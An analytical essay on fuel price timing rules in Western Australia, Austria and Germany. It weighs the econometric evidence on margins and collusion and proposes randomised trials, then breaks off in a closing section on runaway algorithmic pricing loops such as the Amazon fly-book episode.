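Price wars can also indicate how clearly sellers see each other's behavior. If they see it clearly, a war should start only after someone has cut its price, whereas in a noisy market wars also break out when nobody has cheated. A regulator with access to each seller's actual prices could check which pattern fits, although a sudden fall in demand or costs can look like a price war in either case.

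The most direct test would randomly assign different delays to similar markets and compare sellers' margins. It would need at least three lengths of delay, because collusion in a noisy market first becomes easier and then harder as moves slow down. Comparing only an hour with a day could show that slowing sellers raises prices, while comparing only a month with two years could show the opposite.

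## Western Australia's 24-hour price rule

Western Australia has run the longest test of a hold rule. Since January 2001, petrol stations in Perth have set their prices once a day, all at the same time. For the first eight years, their price jumps fell on different days of the week, and the national competition regulator, the ACCC, estimated that the rule had lowered margins. Between 2009 and 2012, the large retailers settled into a weekly schedule of price jumps, and the average margin doubled. The rule was in force throughout, so the rule alone cannot explain why coordination began when it did.

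### One price a day

Under Western Australia's *Petroleum Products Pricing Regulations 2000*, a petrol station must tell the state its next price, normally between 8.30 a.m. and 2 p.m. It may then charge only that price for 24 hours from 6 a.m. the next day. If it sends no new price, the old one carries over. A court can fine a company up to A$100,000 for a breach, though an infringement notice costs A$1,000.

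FuelWatch, the state's price service, publishes the next day's prices at 2.30 p.m. Drivers who see an increase coming have until 6 a.m. to fill up at the old price. Competitors see the new prices half an hour after the deadline for submitting their own, so they cannot match a cut until it has been in force for a day.

A one-day head start is too short to tempt a seller to undercut rivals it expects to face for years. The delay matters more for price increases, because the first station to raise its price must be the only one charging the higher price for a full day.

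### Waiting for someone else to go first

Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, compared retailers' behaviour before and after the rule took effect. Prices followed the same kind of cycle in both periods, close to the one in Maskin and Tirole's model, but increases began differently. Houde (2010), in a survey of research on petrol markets, reports that retailers coordinated their increases closely while they could change prices freely, which is consistent with explicit collusion, but that under the rule they behaved as if in a war of attrition, a contest in which each player would rather let another move first. Wang found that mixed strategies, in which each retailer leaves it partly to chance whether to go first, helped to predict who led.

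A simple example shows why the rule would have this effect. Two chains are at the bottom of the cycle. Each day that both wait costs each of them $1,000 in lost margin. A chain that goes up alone loses $4,000 that day, and its rival follows the next morning. The chain that waited loses nothing, because it picked up the leader's customers. Leading and waiting are equally attractive if the chance that the rival goes up on a given day is

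cost of a day's delay / cost of leading alone = 1,000 / 4,000 = 1/4.

If each chain raises its price with that probability, neither does so on 56% of days, and low prices last an average of 1.3 days longer than if both went up at once. If the chains could change prices every two hours, both costs would shrink to a twelfth and the probability of an increase at each opportunity would be the same, but low prices would last only about two and a half hours longer on average. In this example, the rule gives drivers about one extra day of low prices in each cycle.

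The same delay is also useful to retailers. A chain that sets a high price cannot withdraw it for a day, so its rivals can take the move seriously. Wang concludes that price commitment is important in tacit collusion.

### The regulator's estimate and the Senate inquiry

In 2007 the ACCC estimated that Perth's average petrol margin had fallen by 1.9 Australian cents a litre relative to other cities after the rule took effect. This was a large fall, since the gap between wholesale and retail prices was only about 5 cents. The federal government wanted to extend the scheme nationwide, and in 2008 a Senate committee examined the evidence. Parliament of Australia's *FuelWatch in Western Australia* contains its findings.

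The econometric studies before the committee agreed that Perth's relative margin had fallen, but disagreed about why. The economists Don Harding and Sinclair Davidson and the consultancy Concept Economics attributed the whole fall to the supermarket chain Coles, which entered the Perth petrol market in 2004. The ACCC ran further tests and found that Coles had a much smaller effect than FuelWatch. Informed Sources, a company that collects petrol prices, claimed that the scheme had raised prices by 1 to 1.5 cents. The Australian Institute of Petroleum, which represents the oil companies, told the inquiry that a 24-hour rule would not lower prices for drivers.

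All the econometric studies looked for a sudden, lasting change in the margin at a particular date. The committee acknowledged that this method is poorly suited to detecting gradual change, and FuelWatch seemed to have taken years to reach its full effect. A slow decline that began in 2001 could easily look like a drop in 2004. Wang, who gave evidence, raised the deeper problem that only one capital city had the rule, so there was effectively a single observation, however many prices the economists collected.

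The committee sided with the ACCC. It saw no convincing reason why supermarkets should have affected Perth differently from the eastern cities, which they had also entered. Later research weakens this argument. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) show that Perth's price cycle collapsed when Coles arrived, while the cycles in other Australian cities continued. Prices in Perth did react differently, but that doesn't prove that Coles lowered margins more there.

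Their data show that Perth's weekly price cycle collapsed during the oil price shock that began in June 2008 and was back by April 2009. This also casts doubt on the committee's argument that the cycle's disappearance, while those in Sydney and Melbourne continued, was a sign that FuelWatch was working.

What drivers actually paid was also disputed. The ACCC had found that the average price fell by 1.9 cents but the weekly low by only 0.7 cents. The committee reasoned that the fall in the average price paid must lie between the two. That is true only if drivers keep buying on the same days. Suppose the average was 110 cents before the rule and the weekly low 105, and that they fell to 108.1 and 104.3. A driver who used to fill up on the cheapest day, but now buys on any day, pays 3.1 cents more on average. The committee itself thought that Perth drivers no longer needed to watch prices so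 closely.

Sales figures would have answered this question, but the Parliament of Australia's committee didn't have them. Independent economists could not easily check the price data, because Informed Sources gave it to some academics and refused others. In its interim report, the committee called the economists' "battle of the models" inconclusive, which is still a fair description.

### How the Thursday increase began

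Byrne and de Roos had much better data because FuelWatch records every station's price every day. They collected 1,613,163 prices for regular petrol from 687 stations between January 2001 and January 2015. BP was the largest retailer, with 22% of stations from 2005 on. Caltex had 16%, and the supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths had 16% and 14%.

A jump here means any rise of at least 6 cents in a day. Until April 2009, jumps could come on any day of the week, and the average cycle length ranged from 7 to 35 days. That month, BP restarted the cycle after the oil shock by raising prices at all its stations on a Wednesday. Everyone else followed on Thursday, and the pattern repeated each week until July.

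In August, Caltex began waiting until Friday to raise its prices, and the other retailers did the same. BP kept raising prices on Wednesdays for four months, although this left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days of every week. In December it moved to Friday as well. No retailer was then willing to raise prices first, so the cycle broke down until the end of February 2010.

In textbook theory, a seller that departs from coordinated pricing should expect its rivals to punish it. Byrne and de Roos (2016) point out in *Learning to coordinate*, the working paper that preceded the published study, that BP tried to restart the cycle rather than punish Caltex, and then used its prices to show its rivals what it wanted.

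In March 2010 BP skipped its usual Wednesday price increase for one week and raised prices at 38 of its stations on Thursday. The following week some BP stations went back to Wednesday increases, while Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all raised their prices on Thursday. Apart from BP's move, the three have little in common that would explain why they all changed in the same week.

About ten weeks later, BP skipped another Wednesday price increase. 40 BP stations and 33 Caltex stations raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. BP could infer that these two still needed to see its Wednesday prices before they would raise their own. The next week, BP resumed leading on Wednesday, with 17 stations.

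Five more of these tests followed. In the first two, Coles and Woolworths raised their prices on Thursday without a signal from BP. Meanwhile, BP used fewer and fewer stations to lead increases, usually ten or fewer in 2012, and stopped leading in August of that year. From then on, all the large retailers raised their prices on Thursday, although each had to submit its price before it could see the others'.

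Byrne and de Roos describe the skipped Wednesdays as experiments. BP returned to its old pattern immediately after each one, which suggests that it wasn't choosing its days at random. They also couldn't predict the timing from wholesale costs or from how well recent increases had gone. They can't rule out that the companies also talked to each other, but an agreement made by telephone would not normally take more than three years to put into effect.

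Using fewer leading stations also meant that a chain lost fewer customers when it signalled a price increase. A chain that raises prices first across its whole network loses customers everywhere for a day, whereas one that starts with a dozen stations loses them only at those stations. Once all the chains raise prices together, none loses customers by leading, so the war of attrition ends.

### How the schedule raised margins

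The retailers also settled on how fast to cut prices. BP tried cuts of exactly 2 cents a day between April and June 2009 and resumed them in March 2010. By April 2010, between 55% and 68% of each large retailer's stations were making 2-cent cuts on the days between jumps. By January 2012, the share was about 90% or more at BP, Coles and Woolworths, and 67% at Caltex. Gull, a small independent chain, did not catch up until 2013.

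This is surprising, because a station could gain many sales by cutting its price slightly more. Estimates that Byrne and de Roos cite suggest that a 1% price cut raises a station's sales by about 20%. At a price of 130 cents and a margin of 14, an extra cut of 1 cent, which most stations didn't make, would therefore raise sales by about 15% and profit by about 7% that day.

Under the 2-cent rule, Thursday's margin determined the margin for the whole week. If it was 16 cents, the margins over the next six days were 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 cents, for a weekly average of 10. Each extra cent on Thursday raised that average by a cent. Before 2010, stations had kept cutting until the price was close to cost, so a higher peak could just mean that prices took longer to fall.

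Until August 2012, BP's rivals used its Wednesday price to decide how high to set their own. In at least 90% of weeks, the median Thursday price at each of its three large rivals matched BP's Wednesday price to the cent. BP gradually raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012.

After BP stopped leading, the retailers' Thursday prices varied a little more, but 91% of their stations were still within 2 cents of the median. A station that had gone 2 cents too high on Thursday usually cut its price by 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back in line with the others. Trying a higher price therefore cost a retailer only a day of lost sales, and if others had also gone up, the higher price remained. Stations that missed the median were too high three times as often as they were too low. By January 2015, the typical Thursday margin had reached about 19 cents.

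Across all days, the average margin rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were growing in other Australian cities too, so only part of this increase is specific to Perth. Byrne and de Roos estimate that part at between 1.00 and 3.49 cents, or 19% to 64% of the earlier margin. The low figure comes from a comparison starting in 2003, and the high one from a comparison starting in April 2009, just after the oil shock. The Perth-specific increase is clear, but the threefold range in its estimated size is too wide for weighing the rule's costs against its benefits.

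### What the rule itself caused

The rule was eight years old when the Thursday pattern appeared in 2009, so the rule alone doesn't explain the timing. Neither does market concentration, which had barely changed. Four oil companies ran 65% of Perth's stations before the supermarkets arrived in 2004, and BP, Caltex, Coles and Woolworths ran 68% from 2005. BP's behaviour did change in 2009. The rule and the market structure may both have made BP's strategy possible without making it inevitable.

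In Melbourne, by comparison, stations could change their prices at any time, and Informed Sources tracked them. According to carsales, the ACCC did not find this service specifically anti-competitive in 2007, but thought it gave retailers an advantage over drivers because retailers could see in real time when to change their prices. In 2014 the ACCC took BP, Caltex, Coles, Woolworths and 7-Eleven to court. PYMNTS's *Australia* (2014) reports the allegation that a website with prices updated every 15 minutes had allowed them to collude. The companies denied it.

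A retailer with data that recent can raise prices at a few stations in the morning, see by midday whether competitors have followed, and cut them again if not. In Perth the same test took a day, and the retailer risked losing customers throughout. This may be why the shocks of 2004, 2005 and 2008 stopped Perth's price cycle but not those of other Australian cities. It also fits Wang's finding that retailers coordinated their increases more closely before the rule. On this evidence, holding prices for a day made coordination harder at first.

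But the rule also made it easier for retailers to coordinate. Because each retailer set its price once a day, they had to agree only on a weekday and an amount, and everyone could see who had kept to the pattern when the prices were published that afternoon. Retailers in Melbourne would also have had to agree on an hour, and any of them could have changed its price again the same day. A hold rule can therefore slow the search for a pattern but make the pattern more stable once retailers find it.

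Publishing prices had separate effects. In 2011 BP began rotating which stations raised prices first and spreading them across the city, and its rivals still followed. Byrne and de Roos suggest that the FuelWatch website made this possible, since competitors no longer had to be nearby to notice an increase. Rotation also kept any one station from getting a reputation for being expensive. Drivers could use the same website to avoid the leading stations, but not enough did. Surveys quoted in the 2008 inquiry found that 57% to 60% of people in Western Australia used FuelWatch, while Byrne and de Roos put active daily use of the website at 10% to 15% of shoppers.

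Retailers would have had much of this information without the state. In Melbourne, a private company supplied such information to retailers but not to drivers. Closing FuelWatch's website might therefore not have stopped retailers from watching each other's prices.

Concentration mattered mainly because one retailer, BP, was larger than the rest. BP could raise prices first at a dozen stations and keep most of its network at the lower price. It also ran the only refinery near Perth, so it may have known more about its rivals' costs. Ivaldi and colleagues expect collusion to be easier among similar firms, but similar firms also have the most reason to wait for each other to raise prices first. The Perth case suggests that a dominant firm can solve this problem by going first, and a regulator that adopts a hold rule in a market with such a firm should expect it to try.

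Tam cites a 2017 study by Dewenter and colleagues that found no significant effect of the Western Australian rule on fuel prices. If the rule lowered prices before 2009 and raised them afterwards, the two effects could cancel out in an average over many years, so the result is compatible with both the ACCC's estimate and the later rise in margins.

### Perth in the 2026 oil shock

The war in the Middle East gave the rule another test. According to the ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) of 20 March, regular petrol in Perth cost 163.3 cents a litre on 20 February, 222.8 on 11 March and 240.1 on 18 March, when it was the dearest of the eight capital cities. The table shows the gap between retail and wholesale prices, calculated from the same report:

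| Gap in cents a litre | 20 February | 11 March | 18 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 13.7 | 25.1 | 1.8 |
| Melbourne | 24.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 |
| Brisbane | 36.7 | 24.8 | 0.7 |
| Adelaide | 9.5 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| Perth | 11.3 | 29.1 | 9.3 |

Perth's prices rose quickly. By 11 March they had gone up by 59.5 cents, although wholesale prices had risen by only 41.7 cents. Stations can change their prices every morning, which is often enough to keep up with a shock that lasts for weeks.

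Perth also had the widest gap on both March dates, but both were Wednesdays, when its weekly cycle peaks. If stations were still cutting by 2 cents a day, Wednesday's margin would be 6 cents above the week's average. Without those 6 cents, Perth's gap would have been 23.1 cents on 11 March and 3.3 cents on 18 March, similar to the gaps in the other cities.

Some of the gap could also be insurance against rising costs. Wholesale prices in Perth rose by about 5.3 cents a day between 11 and 18 March. A station that submits its price at 2 p.m. is bound by it until 6 a.m. two days later, and at that pace its cost would rise by almost 9 cents over that period. The wholesale figures for these weeks are also less reliable than usual, because some large suppliers had stopped selling to buyers without contracts.

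Perth's price cycle also affects later figures. The ACCC's *Weekly fuel price monitoring report* (2026) of 24 July shows that petrol rose by 36.5 cents in Perth between 30 June and 22 July, the most of any capital, compared with an average of 28.0 cents in the five largest cities. 30 June was a Tuesday, the low point of Perth's cycle, and 22 July was a Wednesday. The ACCC attributes part of the difference to the cycle.

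The rule can still help drivers who compare prices, even in a week when the average price is high. On that Wednesday the cheapest station in Perth charged 161.3 cents a litre and the average was 185.0, so a driver who used the published prices to find that station would have saved about $9.50 on 40 litres.

The clearest sign of change is the cycle. In 2008 an oil shock broke up Perth's cycle but left those of the eastern cities intact. In 2026 Perth's cycle survived, while those in the other four large cities mostly disappeared. The cycle's day moved from Thursday to Tuesday during another price war in 2015, and to Wednesday by 2026, so retailers can evidently change the schedule without ending the cycle.

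### How to isolate the rule's effect

Smaller towns could provide evidence from beyond a single city. Outside Perth, the rule applies only in places on an official list, which the state has amended nine times since 2003, most recently in January 2025. Where an amendment added a town, economists could compare the change in its margins with the change in similar towns still off the list. They would need another source for prices from before the town joined, perhaps fuel-card records, because FuelWatch would not have collected them. The pattern seen in Perth may also not appear in small towns if they have too few stations or no dominant chain.

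This comparison would measure the combined effect of the hold and price publication, since both begin when a town joins. New South Wales could help separate the two, because its FuelCheck service publishes prices but lets stations change them at any time. The effect of introducing FuelCheck therefore estimates the effect of publication alone. Tam warns against simply comparing price levels in the two states, because drivers, services and retailers differ. Comparing how prices changed after each scheme began would remove the effect of differences that stay constant, but not of those that arise later.

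A state could better isolate the effect of the 24-hour hold by publishing prices everywhere and imposing the hold only in randomly chosen towns. A third group of towns could have the hold with a different changeover hour for each station, which would show whether the shared 6 a.m. start matters. Perth's retailers took more than three years to complete their schedule, so a trial of a few months could easily show lower margins and end before any later rise. The trial would also need daily sales data from each station to show what drivers actually paid.

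## The once-a-day rule in Austria and Germany

Unlike Western Australia's hold rule, the Austrian and German rules are one-sided limits. Published estimates suggest that the once-a-day rule made petrol 23% cheaper in Austria but 5 or 6 cents a litre more expensive in Germany. The Austrian figure is too large to be plausible, and the German one comes from a few weeks during an oil crisis.

### Austria's rule since 2009

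Some accounts date the Austrian rule to 2009 and others to 2011 because the government changed it in January 2011. Fasoula and Schweikert (2019) describe the changes in *Price Regulations and Price Adjustment Dynamics*. From July 2009, fuel stations could raise prices only once a day, at midnight if they were open around the clock, at 8.30 a.m. if they were self-service, and at opening time if they had regular hours. A breach cost €2,000. In January 2011 the government moved every station's increase to noon. A law of July 2011 also made stations report each price change within 30 minutes to the energy regulator, which shows the prices to drivers online.

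In spring 2026, Austria temporarily limited fuel price increases to three a week in response to the oil crisis. The government adopted the limit on 11 March, according to *Maßnahmen zur Dämpfung der Treibstoffpreise* (2026), an analysis by the Austrian parliament's budget office (Budgetdienst).

Too much else was happening in those weeks to tell whether a tighter limit has a larger effect. Between 23 February and 16 March the price of petrol before tax rose from 65.1 to 84.6 cents a litre, an increase larger than a normal margin. On 25 March parliament gave the government the power to cut fuel tax and to limit margins directly. The margin limits already applied in April, according to a Bundeskanzleramt (2026) proposal to renew them for May, and the Austrian Bundesregierung (2026) later extended them to 30 September. Austria is therefore a poor comparison for Germany that spring.

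### A 23% fall compared with the margin

*Price Effects of the Austrian Fuel Price Fixing Act* estimates that immediately after the rule took effect, petrol was 23.4% cheaper and diesel 6.6% cheaper than they would have been without it. It uses the synthetic control method, in which economists compare Austria with a weighted mix of other places. They choose the weights so that the mix follows Austrian prices closely before the rule, and treat any later gap as the rule's effect.

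A limit on when stations may raise prices doesn't change fuel tax or the international price of refined petrol. It can lower the pump price only by squeezing what lies between, so the margin is roughly the most that prices could fall. Fasoula and Schweikert provide the numbers for a check. They compared Austrian prices before tax with the European spot price, which is the price of refined fuel for immediate delivery. Before July 2009, the long-run relationship for petrol, in cents a litre, was

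retail price = 15.1 + 0.961 × spot price.

At a spot price of 40 cents, stations charged 53.6 cents before tax, a margin of 13.6 cents. Their equations for the other periods and for diesel give these margins at the same spot price:

| Period | Rule on increases | Petrol margin (cents) | Diesel margin (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2004 to June 2009 | None | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| July 2009 to December 2010 | Once a day, hour depends on station | 13.9 | 12.0 |
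| January 2011 to March 2016 | Once a day, at noon | 14.1 | 14.0 |

Under the first version of the rule, petrol cost 53.9 cents before tax. If the rule lowered the price by 23.4%, petrol would have cost 70.4 cents without it, and stations would have earned a margin of about 30 cents, more than twice their earlier margin. If the 23.4% refers to pump prices including tax, the implied margin is even larger.

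More likely, prices in the comparison group rose for other reasons, such as tax changes or exchange rates in the months after the financial crisis. The diesel estimate is easier to believe because it implies a fall of 3.7 cents, but it comes from the same method, and that method's failure for petrol is a reason to doubt the diesel result too.

The table compares Austria only with its own past, so the rule may still have lowered prices modestly. If the petrol margin had kept pace with inflation of 2% a year, it would have risen by nearly 2 cents between the first period and the last. It rose by half a cent, so it may have fallen slightly in real terms. Fasoula and Schweikert also cite the 2017 study by Dewenter and colleagues, which compared price changes in Austria with those in places without the rule and found that the rule lowered prices.

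The January 2011 change bears on synchrony because it gave stations a common time to raise prices, noon, without changing how often they could raise them. The diesel margin then rose by 2 cents, but the petrol margin barely moved. If raising prices at the same time had made coordination easier, both margins should have risen. Fuel tax and the reporting rules also changed in 2011, and the source of the price data changed in 2012, so the diesel increase may have another cause.

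### How quickly costs reach the pump

Fasoula and Schweikert mainly studied the common complaint that petrol prices rise quickly when costs rise and fall slowly when costs fall. They found the opposite in Austria before the rule, when half of a cost increase took 15 days to reach the petrol price and half of a cost decrease took 10. Under the first version of the rule, the times fell to four days for increases and three for decreases. From 2011 both were four days.

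For diesel, only cost increases reached the pump significantly faster than before. Fasoula and Schweikert call the rule a partial success, meaning that prices followed costs more closely.

Drivers may not see that as an improvement. Suppose the cost of petrol rises by 5 cents, stays there for two months and then falls back. At the old speeds, and assuming prices adjust at a steady rate, drivers gained more from prices rising slowly than they lost from prices falling slowly. The net gain was about 0.3 cents a litre over four months, and it disappears when both speeds are equal. That is trivial next to a margin of 14 cents, so these results are weak evidence on whether the rule made fuel cheaper. They also don't show that the rule caused the change in speed, because Fasoula and Schweikert had no comparison country and their first period includes the 2008 oil price crash.

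### Fewer price changes in Germany

After 2013, German petrol stations went from one price cycle a day to seven or eight. Then war in Iran drove up oil prices. Between the end of February and 25 March 2026, E10 petrol rose by almost 28 cents a litre and diesel by 51 cents, according to cartel office figures in tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026).

A draft of the noon rule published by Table.Media (2026) is dated 17 March, and the Bundestag passed the law nine days later. The rule took effect at every station in Germany on 1 April, so researchers had no German stations without it to use as a comparison.

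The German government's *Bilanz des Kraftstoffmaßnahmenpakets* (2026), a reply to questions from the Left party, puts the number of price changes at 20 to 22 a day before the rule and six or seven afterwards. The cartel office also reported clearly fewer price fluctuations in a July summary, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026).

Stations also cut prices less often, although the rule doesn't limit cuts. If each of the seven or eight old cycles began with one increase, stations used to make between 12 and 15 cuts a day. They now make five or six, partly because they have only one increase a day to reverse. The drop also fits the critics' argument that a station hesitates to cut a price it can't raise again until noon.

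The German government says the rule produced the more reliable price information it had asked for. The Left party's first question was about the level of prices, and the government didn't claim that the rule had lowered them.

Its figures on breaches need similar care, because they are a share of all price changes, and most of those are legal cuts. In the first month, less than 3% of changes broke the rule. If one change in every six or seven is a permitted increase, 3% of all changes would be almost one increase in five. Well over 90% of the breaches came between 11.30 a.m. and 12.30 p.m., and the government attributes at least some of them to technical problems with the new system. An increase at 12.04 does drivers little harm, but the breaches show that even a simple timing rule can be hard for thousands of businesses to follow exactly.

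### Petrol margins in the first two weeks

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, by economists in Düsseldorf and Mannheim, covers 18 March to 15 April. It measures petrol margins at 14,681 stations against a three-day average of the wholesale price in the Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp region. It uses an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from the two weeks before the rule and tests whether margins shifted abruptly from that trend on 1 April. The model also controls for days of the week, holidays and permanent differences between stations.

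Petrol margins jumped by 5.7 to 6.4 cents a litre, depending on which of these are included. With all of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 8.3 cents. Including value-added tax, a margin increase of 5.7 cents adds about €2.70 to the price of 40 litres.

The jump in the petrol margin was probably real, judging by the day-by-day estimates. In the two weeks before the rule, the margin stayed within about 2 cents of its level on 31 March. It rose as soon as the rule took effect, peaked at about 8 cents above that level in the first week, and settled at just under 6 cents above it.

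That first week included Easter, when traffic is unusual and wholesale markets close. The economists estimated the missing holiday prices from crude oil prices and used the last known price for weekends. Their peak therefore depends partly on estimated costs.

At the estimated rates of decline, the increase would disappear after one to two months, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that it was fading at all. If it was a first reaction to an unfamiliar rule, it could wear off as stations learn how low they can safely start. Margins could also keep growing, as they did in Perth once retailers had found a pattern.

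The large number of stations also makes the result look more certain than it is. The study has 423,823 observations of petrol margins but covers only 29 days, and on any day all stations react to the same news about the war. The economists adjusted their error estimates for this, but such adjustments are unreliable with so few days. A simple check would be to run the same model on other dates in March, when no rule began. If it often found jumps of 5 cents, the jump on 1 April would be weak evidence that the rule had an effect.

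*Bayesian Causal Estimation of Germany's Recent Fuel Price Policy*, from the research institute RWI, uses a different method and finds that the rule raised petrol prices by nearly 5 cents. It fits a Bayesian structural time series model to prices from before the rule and uses it to forecast how they would have continued without the rule, with a range of likely values. The estimated effect is the difference between the actual price and the forecast.

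The agreement between the studies is more reassuring about their method than about what caused the price rise. Both examine the same country, date and oil crisis, so anything else that pushed up German petrol prices in early April could bias both estimates. The estimates may also be further apart than they seem. If RWI's figure is for the pump price, it is about 4 cents before value-added tax, compared with almost 6 in the first study.

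### Why diesel seemed not to move

The noon rule applies equally to diesel, but neither study found a clear effect on it. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* offers several explanations. Diesel buyers may respond more strongly to price because they drive more. Diesel was also already very expensive, and stations may have feared a public reaction or new regulation if it reached €2.50 a litre.

The rule's effect on diesel may not have differed from its effect on petrol. The study's estimate for diesel is an increase of 2.3 cents, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to 7.3, which includes both zero and the 5.7 cents found for petrol. Before the rule began, the daily diesel margin had ranged from about 15 cents below its 31 March level to 5 cents above it, so an effect of 5 cents could easily go unnoticed.

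Better diesel data would help show why petrol margins rose. If stations set a high noon price as insurance against rising costs, diesel margins should have risen at least as much, because the cost of diesel was less predictable. If diesel margins did not rise, insurance is unlikely to explain the rise in petrol margins.

### Stations or their suppliers

The government describes the same weeks differently. It says the gap between pump and wholesale prices rose on 1 April, fell, peaked again on 8 April and then dropped to roughly its level at the end of March. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, however, finds a petrol margin almost 6 cents higher in mid-April.

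The choice of wholesale price could explain the difference. Suppose petrol costs 70 cents a litre in Rotterdam throughout, while German wholesalers raise their price from 72 to 77 cents and stations raise theirs from 84 to 89. The margin over the Rotterdam price grows by 5 cents, but the margin over the German wholesale price stays at 12 cents because the wholesalers took the whole increase.

The government also found that the gap between crude oil and wholesale petrol prices widened in early April and stayed wide. That would fit the example if the government used German wholesale prices, but it didn't specify which ones in its answer. In that case, stations would have raised their own margins for about a week, and the lasting increase would have come from earlier in the supply chain.

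The noon rule doesn't apply to wholesalers, so a lasting increase at the wholesale level would weaken the case that the rule caused it, but wouldn't be conclusive. Six companies account for 84% of German fuel sales, and companies that own both refineries and stations can take the profit from a higher pump price at either the refinery or the station. To separate refinery profits from station profits, researchers would need the prices that individual stations paid for their fuel, which the cartel office can demand in an investigation.

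### Who paid more, by hour and by chain

Under the noon rule, German prices are lowest from about 7 a.m. to noon and highest from noon to 4 p.m. Drivers who can choose when to refuel can easily save money by doing so in the morning, but someone who runs low on a motorway at 1 p.m. has to pay the day's highest price.

*Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* reports that margins fell in the morning, but it compares each hour with midnight, not with the same hour before the rule. The rule's effect on petrol margins was about 5 cents lower at 7 a.m. than at midnight, and about 4 cents higher at noon. If the midnight margin rose by about 6 cents, close to the average increase for the day, drivers paid about 10 cents more than before at noon and about 1 cent more even at 7 a.m., the best hour for them.

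Commuters who fill up on the way to work lost least, because 7 a.m. used to be the most expensive time of day. People who waited for the old evening low lost more. The average driver's loss depends on how many drivers switched to buying in the morning, which the study can't measure because it has data on prices but not on sales. If enough drivers switched, the average price they paid could have risen by much less than 6 cents.

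Chain size made less difference. Petrol margins rose by about 6.5 cents at brands with fewer than 50 stations, 6.2 cents at medium-sized brands and 5.7 cents at those with 400 or more. These increases were similar, so the rule did not mainly benefit one group. The economists suggest that large chains held back because regulators watch them more closely. Alternatively, small companies without refineries may have raised margins more as insurance against sudden rises in wholesale prices, to which they are more exposed.

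Regional differences were somewhat larger. The increase was about 1.2 cents greater in the south than in western Germany, and 0.7 to 0.9 cents greater in the east. The estimates for the east contradict the study's introduction, which describes the effect there as weaker or absent.

Independent stations had the largest increase in margins, but more than two thirds of those surveyed by their trade association wanted to abolish the rule completely, according to dpa-AFX's *Freie Tankstellen fordern Ende der 12-Uhr-Regel* (2026). Many also reported technical problems in applying it. A higher margin per litre doesn't guarantee a higher profit if customers buy elsewhere or at the cheapest hour, and the increase measured in April may have disappeared by August.

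### The campaign to abolish the rule

In May, a survey by the motoring club ADAC found that most drivers were critical of the rule (Auto-Medienportal, 2026). On 23 September, the club called for the rule to be abolished. According to dpa-AFX's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026), ADAC conceded that the rule had greatly reduced the number of price changes but complained of even larger price swings over the day.

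This is consistent with the cartel office's finding of fewer fluctuations. A price that moves up and down by 9 cents eight times a day fluctuates more often than one that jumps by 28 cents at noon and then declines, but over a much smaller range. *Analyse 12h-Spritpreis-Regel* (2026), from the price-comparison site benzinpreis.de, forecast a change of about that size before the rule began. Drivers can plan around one large swing more easily than eight small ones, but those who can't plan lose more.

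Critics also point out that fuel did not become cheaper. That alone is weak evidence against the rule, because crude oil prices affect fuel prices far more than the rule does. When E10 passed €2 a litre in May, the ADAC itself named crude oil as the main cause. The estimated increase in petrol margins is a stronger argument for abolition.

The dispute reached the Bundesrat, which had let the noon rule pass without objection in March. At Schleswig-Holstein's request, it put the rule on its agenda for 25 September, according to dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026). The Bundesrat can press for repeal but can't repeal a federal law alone. The draft of March 2026 allowed the government to suspend the rule more quickly, by regulation with the Bundestag's consent. The official evaluation is due in spring 2027.

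### A comparison that would settle the effect

If the rule were abolished everywhere on one day and margins then fell, nobody could tell whether the repeal or a change in the oil market was the cause. The rule's introduction created the same problem.

Lawmakers could instead lift the rule for a year in some of Germany's roughly 400 districts, chosen at random, and keep it in the others. Oil prices and national tax changes would affect both groups, so a lasting difference between their margins would be due to the rule. All stations in a district would have to switch together, because a station with the rule would otherwise compete with an unregulated one across the road. Researchers could leave out stations near district borders for the same reason.

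Such a trial could detect small effects. If the change in margins over the year varies across districts with a standard deviation of 3 cents for unrelated reasons, 100 districts in each group would give a 95% margin of error of about 0.8 cents, so an effect of 5 cents would be easy to detect. A third group could keep the noon rule but show drivers only the cheapest half of prices, as Austria does, to test Duso's view that the display accounts for most of the effect.

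Without a trial, the best substitute is a comparison with neighbouring countries that had no such rule. Researchers would subtract tax from pump prices, use the same wholesale price for every country and check whether German margins moved with those abroad before April. The margins might not have moved together. In ADAC's *Hohe Kraftstoffpreise* (2026), a submission to the lobbying register, the club says that since the war began, German fuel prices have at times risen twice as much as those in other European countries.

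A study that runs through the summer also has to separate the noon rule's effect from that of a temporary tax cut. Germany cut fuel tax in May and June, and taxes rose again by 17 cents a litre on 1 July, according to *Ende des „Tankrabatts“* (2026), a statement by the fuel industry association en2x. The cartel office found that companies had passed on most but not all of the cut. If they kept a tenth of it, their margins would have risen by about 1.4 cents a litre before value-added tax, independently of the noon rule.

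As in Western Australia, researchers would also need sales data to know what drivers paid, but here they would need it by the hour. Stations record every sale at the till, so the government could ask a random sample of stations for hourly totals in time for the evaluation.

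## Whether slowing agents stops runaway loops and crashes

Slowing agents down reduces the damage when each keeps reacting to the others' last moves, but the benefit is much less certain when one move by each agent is enough to cause a crash. Runaway loops and crashes can do damage in minutes, whereas a petrol margin that is a few cents too high does it over months, so they look like a better reason to slow agents down.

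### A book for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley looked for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen worked out why by reloading the page for days (*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011).

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each formula makes some sense alone. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a hair. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have bought profnath's to fill an order, so it had to charge more. Together, the formulas multiplied the price in each round by

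0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268.

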